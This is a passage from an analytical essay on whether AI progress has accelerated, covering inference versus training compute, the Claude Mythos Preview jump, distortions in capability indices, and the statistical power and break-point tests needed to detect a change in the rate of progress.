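Ord attributes an even larger role to inference compute. He reanalysed the comparison that led Ho and Berg to estimate that training and longer answers contributed about equally to the gains from reasoning. Like them, he assumed that the reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even with extended thinking switched off, the reasoning model wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's. Ord therefore plotted the reasoning model's scores against answer length and estimated its score at the older model's answer length. He attributed the difference between the two models' scores at that length to training and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

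| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers were 30 times as long and cost 30 times as much. Ord's method improves on an equal split, but it still divides credit for a gain that needed both the new training method and the longer answers. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of such long answers. The older model would probably have gained much less from the extra tokens, so some of the gain in the third column also depends on the new training method.

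The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and it explains a jump in scores better than a change of slope, because making answers 30 times as long raises scores only once. To keep the slope doubled in the example at the start of this section, the compute used per answer would have to grow tenfold every year. Ord considers a comparison between successive generations of reasoning models the more important test, but outsiders lack the data to run it.

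Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes that inference compute drove most of the recent progress. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he points out that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. He proposes measuring what an AI system costs to complete a task as a fraction of what a human would cost. If models complete tasks ten times as long for ten times the cost, that fraction has stayed the same, and Greenblatt would not call the improvement inference scaling.

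He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions, such as the gold-medal-level results in the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data to explain the distinction, so they are not evidence for it. A reader suggested testing it directly by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

METR's published cost curves for models up to GPT-5 provide weak evidence for Ord's view. At their most economical, the models cost between about 40 cents and $40 for work that would take a person an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour of human work. But the sample is small, and the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that may be too high.

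Greenblatt's distinction matters more for time horizons than for the benchmarks in Ord's analysis, because a mathematics problem stays the same size when a new model attempts it. If that model needs 30 times as many tokens to solve the same problem, its cost relative to a human's has risen, which is Greenblatt's own measure. Ord can therefore be right about the first reasoning models on fixed tests, and Greenblatt about longer projects since then.

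### Whether larger runs explain the gains of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most disputed case. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an unusually large training run one of the two most plausible explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. The other explanation is chance, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

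A rough calculation shows that size could matter this much. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, six months of progress is 7.8 points and two months is 2.6, so the excess is about 5 points. If a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 6 points, as in the example above, a fivefold rise adds about 4. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, training compute would rise 25-fold and add about 8 points. But price is a poor guide to size, since it also reflects demand and profit margins.

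Claude Opus 4.7 fits this explanation. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos, and it was back on the older trend. A general improvement in algorithms should have helped both models, unless it came too late to be used in Opus 4.7.

Other evidence suggests that Mythos was not trained with an exceptional amount of compute. Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that training took about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly in line with the long-run trend for leading models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret. Todd doubts that AI assistance was the main cause of the gains, because he estimates that it was speeding up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

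The best evidence on the 2026 gains as a whole is METR's finding, quoted by The Indian Express, that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute may still have contributed a lot to Mythos itself, because one model can use far more compute than the last even when the average growth rate is unchanged. The finding covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable evidence for other developers.

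### Points on an index are not units of efficiency

Even with perfect data on compute, researchers would still have to convert points on an index into efficiency. They usually assume that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points anywhere on the index. If it adds more points at the top than at the bottom, steady progress will appear to speed up when models reach the top.

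The benchmark data can't fully establish that $k$ is constant. The ECI is built on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark, with only its position and steepness varying. That assumption determines how many points separate a score of 50% from one of 80%. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order while changing the distances between them, so a trend that is straight on one scale may bend on another.

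The benchmarks also changed around 2024. Many of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were trained to improve. Their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, so the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in scores. The fitting procedure is meant to correct for this, but it includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards one another. Without the penalty, the new benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones'.

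If the true difference is twofold and the fit corrects for only a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of 1.33 would go into the capability scores. A steady gain of 8.3 points a year would then appear to rise to about 11. Epoch AI's bent line rises to 15.5 points a year, so in this example the index would account for about two-fifths of the apparent speed-up.

METR's time horizon could have a similar fault, because its short tasks are mostly single actions and its long tasks require many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 98% to 99%, its success rate rises from 82% to 90% on ten-step tasks but nearly triples, from 13% to 37%, on hundred-step tasks. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like an acceleration once models reach the longer tasks. If so, the ECI and the time horizon may both have started rising faster in 2024 partly because both began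 to rely on harder tasks with several steps.

The distortion could also be in the opposite direction. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a lower $k$ for the newest family of Llama models than for the two older ones. If the decline is real, gaining a point at the top of the scale takes more effective compute than gaining one lower down, so the index understates any acceleration. Three families from one developer are too few to establish the direction of the distortion.

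Developers could measure $k$ directly by training small and large models with each year's recipe and testing all of them on the same benchmarks. The difference between sizes would give the effect of compute, and the difference between recipes at equal size would give the effect of algorithms. This would also address Whitfill's objection, since the experimenters would choose the amount of compute without regard to how good the recipe was. The main obstacle is the cost of large training runs with outdated methods, which have little commercial value.

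## Could the data show a change of rate?

Even if researchers could measure the algorithmic efficiency of every model correctly, they might not be able to tell whether the rate of progress had changed. Models from the same month differ several-fold in efficiency, while a gradual change of rate bends the trend only slightly. A test on too few models will usually miss such a change, and if it finds one, it will probably overestimate its size.

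### How many models a test needs

In history B from the invented examples, the rate rises evenly from one doubling a year to two over six years, so progress after $t$ years is $t + t^2/12$ doublings. A researcher, not knowing this, fits the curve $a + bt + ct^2$ to $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years. The coefficient $c$ captures the acceleration. Its true value is 1/12, and it would be zero under steady progress.

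The estimate of $c$ has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of

$$\text{SE}(c) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{180}{nT^4}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter of the models around the trend, in doublings. The 180 is there because a straight line can reproduce most of the rise in $t^2$. The part it can't reproduce has a variance of only $T^4/180$, and the estimate of $c$ depends entirely on that part.

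If a typical model is off trend by a factor of 3, $\sigma$ is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, and over six years the standard error is $0.59/\sqrt{n}$. The usual test reports a change if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rate is steady. For the test to detect a real acceleration 80% of the time, $c$ must be about 2.8 standard errors:

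$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.59}{1/12}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

Smaller samples do much worse:

| Independent models | Chance of detecting the acceleration | Smallest significant rise in the rate (true rise: 1 doubling a year) | Chance that the fitted curve shows a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 50 | 17% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 29% | 1.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 51% | 1.0 | 2% |
| 390 | 80% | 0.7 | 0.3% |

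With 50 models, a test that detects no change is very weak evidence of a steady rate. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that steady progress and this acceleration are equally likely. The test detects no change 95% of the time if progress is steady and 83% of the time if it is accelerating, so that result raises the probability of steady progress from 50% to only 53%. With 390 models, the same result would raise it to 83%.

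A positive result from 50 models overstates the acceleration by at least a factor of two, because only estimates of at least 2.0 are statistically significant.

The number of models needed grows with the square of the scatter. A typical deviation of a factor of 2 would require about 160 models, but even a factor of 3 is probably too low for real models. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within single developers corresponds to a typical deviation of a factor of 4.3, and the test would need about 690 models.

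A larger acceleration is easier to detect. If the rate rose from one doubling a year to three, 100 models would be enough. A short window makes detection much harder, because the standard error depends on the square of the window's length. Detecting a rise from one doubling a year to two within three years would take about 1,600 models.

All of these numbers assume that researchers can observe efficiency directly. In practice they often estimate it from performance, compute and date together, and compute rises with date. The cost of this is easiest to see if they fit separate lines to the first and last three years, where the average rates are 1.25 and 1.75 doublings a year. With efficiency known, they would need about 420 models to detect the difference. If they must also estimate the effect of compute within each half, the number becomes

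$$n = \frac{420}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the logarithm of compute and date within each half. A correlation of 0.5 raises the number to 560, 0.7 to about 820, and 0.9 to about 2,200.

Fitting one curve to the whole period, with a single effect for compute, avoids much of this loss. Steady growth in compute resembles steady algorithmic progress, so it doesn't hide a change in the rate of that progress. But if compute grew faster in some years, as it seems to have done around 2018 and 2019, the regression can't easily distinguish that change from a change in the rate of algorithmic progress.

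### Why real datasets are worth less than their size

Real models are not spread evenly over time. Suppose a researcher has 200 models and compares the rate in two five-year periods. If only 20 of the models come from the first period, the comparison is no more precise than one with 72 models split equally between the periods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had this problem with their data from before 2017.

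Models from the same paper are not independent either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of such models. If a paper contributes $m$ models, all with the same publication date, they are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1 + 0.45\,(m-1)}$$

independent ones for estimating a trend over time. Three models are worth 1.6. The 14 models that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues first collected from a single paper, on Meta's OPT models, are worth about two.

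The roughly 180 models in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' main analysis include up to three per paper, so they could carry as little information as 95 independent models. If they had all come from the six years in the example, a test on them would have detected the acceleration between 28% and 48% of the time. The correlation between models matters less for estimating the average rate. When the researchers kept all the models and corrected for it, they estimated a doubling time of 8.1 months, close to their main result.

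Missing records can affect the estimated rate. In one check, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured training data by the number of tokens a model had processed, counting repeated passes through the same text. They didn't know the number of passes for about 90 models. Leaving these models out gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, while assuming one pass for each gave 9.1 months. Both estimates have wide intervals, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is larger than many changes of rate that researchers are looking for. Undisclosed compute is more worrying because the models left out for that reason are mostly recent and proprietary, so the later part of a series may cover a different kind of developer from the earlier part.

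Changes in how researchers test models can create a false jump in measured progress. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one older network with an otherwise unchanged design, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered perplexity by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. Many developers made this switch around the time of the first GPT models.

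The choice of training text can have a similar effect. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to one model's training data, without increasing the total amount, cut its perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. GPT-2's training text excluded Wikipedia, which makes GPT-2 look worse on such tests and later progress look faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues expect that few models in their data have this problem and that most differences in testing act as noise. That is reasonable when estimating an average rate over a decade, but a change in training text or testing at one date is a bigger problem when testing whether the rate of progress changed at that date.

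Newer measures have a similar problem. METR acknowledges that it has not timed people on most of its longer tasks and relies on estimates of how long they would take. In a January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons, it warns that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If people needed only half the estimated time for the longer tasks, GPT-5's horizon would be about 69 minutes instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled about every eight months between October 2024 and August 2025, the same pace as before.

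Many analyses use only models that set a record when they came out. This avoids having to track every weaker model, and it describes the frontier, which most forecasters care about. But it leaves few data points, each of which partly reflects luck, and it makes the trend depend on how many models developers release. If the scatter in efficiency is a factor of 3, the best of 20 models released in a year will be about 2.2 times as efficient, on average, as the best of five. A rise from five releases a year to 20 would therefore roughly double the record efficiency even if the average model were no better.

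### Testing for a break

To test for a break, researchers compare a fit with no change to one in which some parameters change at a date $\tau$. A standard measure of the improvement is

$$F(\tau) = \frac{(S_0 - S_\tau)/k}{S_\tau/(n-m)}$$

where $S_0$ is the sum of squared errors without a break, $S_\tau$ the sum with one, $k$ the number of parameters that change and $m$ the total number of parameters. A break always reduces the errors a little, so $F$ must pass a threshold before the result counts.

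The threshold depends on how the researcher chose the date. If the researcher fixed the date in advance, for example at the release of the first reasoning model, and one parameter changes, the 5% threshold is about 3.8. But researchers often try every date and keep the one with the largest $F$, which requires a higher threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives the correct thresholds for this case. The ordinary theory fails because, if nothing changed, there is no true break date to estimate.

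The corrected table in Andrews (2003) gives a threshold of 8.7 for a search over the middle 70% of the data. A researcher who searched for the best date but kept the threshold of 3.8 would find a false break about a third of the time. Choosing the date by eye and then testing it has the same effect, because looking through the data for a date is an informal search.

Even the stricter thresholds can be too lenient. They assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way over time, but dates and compute both keep rising. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the scatter is uneven. AI data often have both problems, partly because scores for early models are less certain than those for later ones. O'Reilly and Whelan's remedy was to calculate the threshold from simulated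 data that resemble the real series.

Hansen's 2012 lecture on economic forecasting, *Structural Breaks*, shows how much this can matter. His example is US economic growth in quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. By Andrews's thresholds, the evidence for a break was significant at the 1% level. But when Hansen ran the same search on simulated series with no break, about 11% gave a result at least as strong, so the evidence was no longer significant. He had about 200 observations, while Epoch AI's analysis of the bend in its capability index used 17 record-setting models.

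The estimated date was even less certain. The best-fitting date for the break was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, but such a narrow interval is unreliable if the evidence for a break is weak. Another method, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, when the data end.

Breaks near the end of a series are the hardest to detect. The standard search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to a few points at either end is too uncertain. But in AI the dispute is often about the newest models, so waiting for more releases is usually the only good way to find out whether one of them started a new trend.

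A jump can also look like a change of slope in a test. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year for six years, with one extra doubling all at once after four and a half years. In the best-fitting quadratic, the rate is 0.94 doublings a year higher at the end of the period than at the start, almost the same increase as in the example of a real acceleration. Separate lines fitted to the two halves also suggest acceleration, with slopes of 1 and 1.5 doublings a year. If the jump comes after one and a half years instead, progress seems to slow down in the quadratic fit.

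Allowing for both a jump and a new slope avoids this mistake but adds a parameter. When the break date is chosen by searching the data, the threshold for $k$ times $F$ rises from 8.7 to 11.7. The test also needs more data to separate the two effects.

### Detecting a sudden speed-up in simulated data

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how soon their capability scores would reveal an acceleration. They generated simulated models whose capability grew at a steady rate until a chosen date and faster after it. In their example, they spread 600 models over ten years, tested each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and estimated capability from the benchmark scores alone. They fitted a line with one bend to the leading models and reported an acceleration if the slope rose by more than a set factor.

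When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. It did not detect larger accelerations much sooner. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

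This is far more encouraging than the calculation that required 390 models, mainly because the simulated scores have little scatter. In the example, the noise in a model's capability is 0.05 units, or about one month of progress at the usual rate of 0.55 units a year. By comparison, a threefold deviation in efficiency is about a year of progress. The simulated change is also sudden, whereas a rate that takes six years to double, as in the earlier example, would rise by only about 4% in the first three months. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and would need different methods.

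When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one in 14% to 54% of cases (38% on average), depending on the amount of noise and the length of the observation period. Real data could produce even more false alarms, because the simulation assumed normally distributed errors, and three of the four statistical tests that Ho, Denain and colleagues ran on the real errors rejected that assumption.

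Because the method gives so many false alarms, a positive result is weak evidence on its own. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only about 72%. Ho, Denain and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. They call it ad hoc and suggest replacing it with established statistical methods.

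Applied to real data from 2023 onward, the same procedure placed a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This increase, a factor of 1.95, fell just short of the study's twofold threshold for a detection. Including the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the factor to about 1.7. The evidence for a bend in 2024 is stronger than this result alone suggests, because other measures and later models also support it.

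### Telling accelerating curves apart

Identifying the shape of an acceleration takes much more data than detecting one. In the six-year example, the rate rises smoothly, but a line with one bend in the middle can stay within 9% of the true efficiency at every date, with a typical error of about 4%. If individual models are off trend by a factor of 3, a researcher would need about 6,300 models to tell the smooth curve from the bent line with 80% power, 16 times as many as to detect the acceleration. A close fit to either a quadratic or a trend break is therefore hardly any reason to prefer it to the other.

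To allow for this, Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026 and looked for all those that predicted about as well as the best. It repeated the comparison with single models or blocks of days left out, and a curve joined this group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve can therefore qualify by beating the winner after the removal of just one model.

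This procedure can show whether a ranking depends on a single release, which is a real risk with so few data points. But it can't give the probability that a curve is correct, and Epoch AI itself calls it "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test". Removing one of 17 models typically shifts an estimate by only a quarter of its standard error, much less than drawing a new set of models would. A curve could therefore fall outside the group even though a slightly different set of releases would have ranked it first.

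The prediction period is also short. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, it began in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, and covered less than two years. Almost any curve that allowed for faster growth would have predicted the scores well after that date, whether the cause was a jump, a break or a gradual acceleration. Five of the eight curves could only stay straight or speed up, so the comparison was poorly suited to finding a gradual slowdown.

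Researchers have debated a similar question about older information technology for decades. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, described 100 years of exponential growth but added that progress seemed to be accelerating. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series of record-setting performance in storage, data transmission and computing, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. Earlier researchers had fitted a constant growth rate to each series.

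Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve that includes steady exponential growth as a special case. They also allowed for neighbouring records tending to fall on the same side of the trend. In all six series, the doubling time had shortened, and they could reject a constant rate. The length of the series helped a great deal because, by the formula for the standard error of $c$, detecting the same bend in a series ten times as long takes one ten-thousandth as many points.

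Even so, they could not tell which accelerating curve was right. They compared a hyperbola, a line with one bend on a logarithmic scale, and a double exponential, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The curves were close together over the historical data, but their extrapolations "diverge wildly". The hyperbolas also reached infinite performance at a finite date, but that date was too uncertain to be meaningful.

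One of Nagy and colleagues' tests probably overstated the evidence for a break. They searched for the best date to bend the line, then seem to have counted that date as an ordinary extra parameter, which is too lenient by Andrews's argument. This problem doesn't affect their rejection of a constant rate in favour of the hyperbola. They did not treat the estimated breaks as technological revolutions, and they cited a warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing the segments afterwards.

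Their result did not settle the debate. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) still describes long-run progress in individual technologies as exponential, with constant yearly rates, and cites a dozen works in support, including one by Nagy published after that result. Both descriptions can be useful, since a slowly rising rate looks constant over a few decades, and the record of AI progress since 2017 is much shorter than that.
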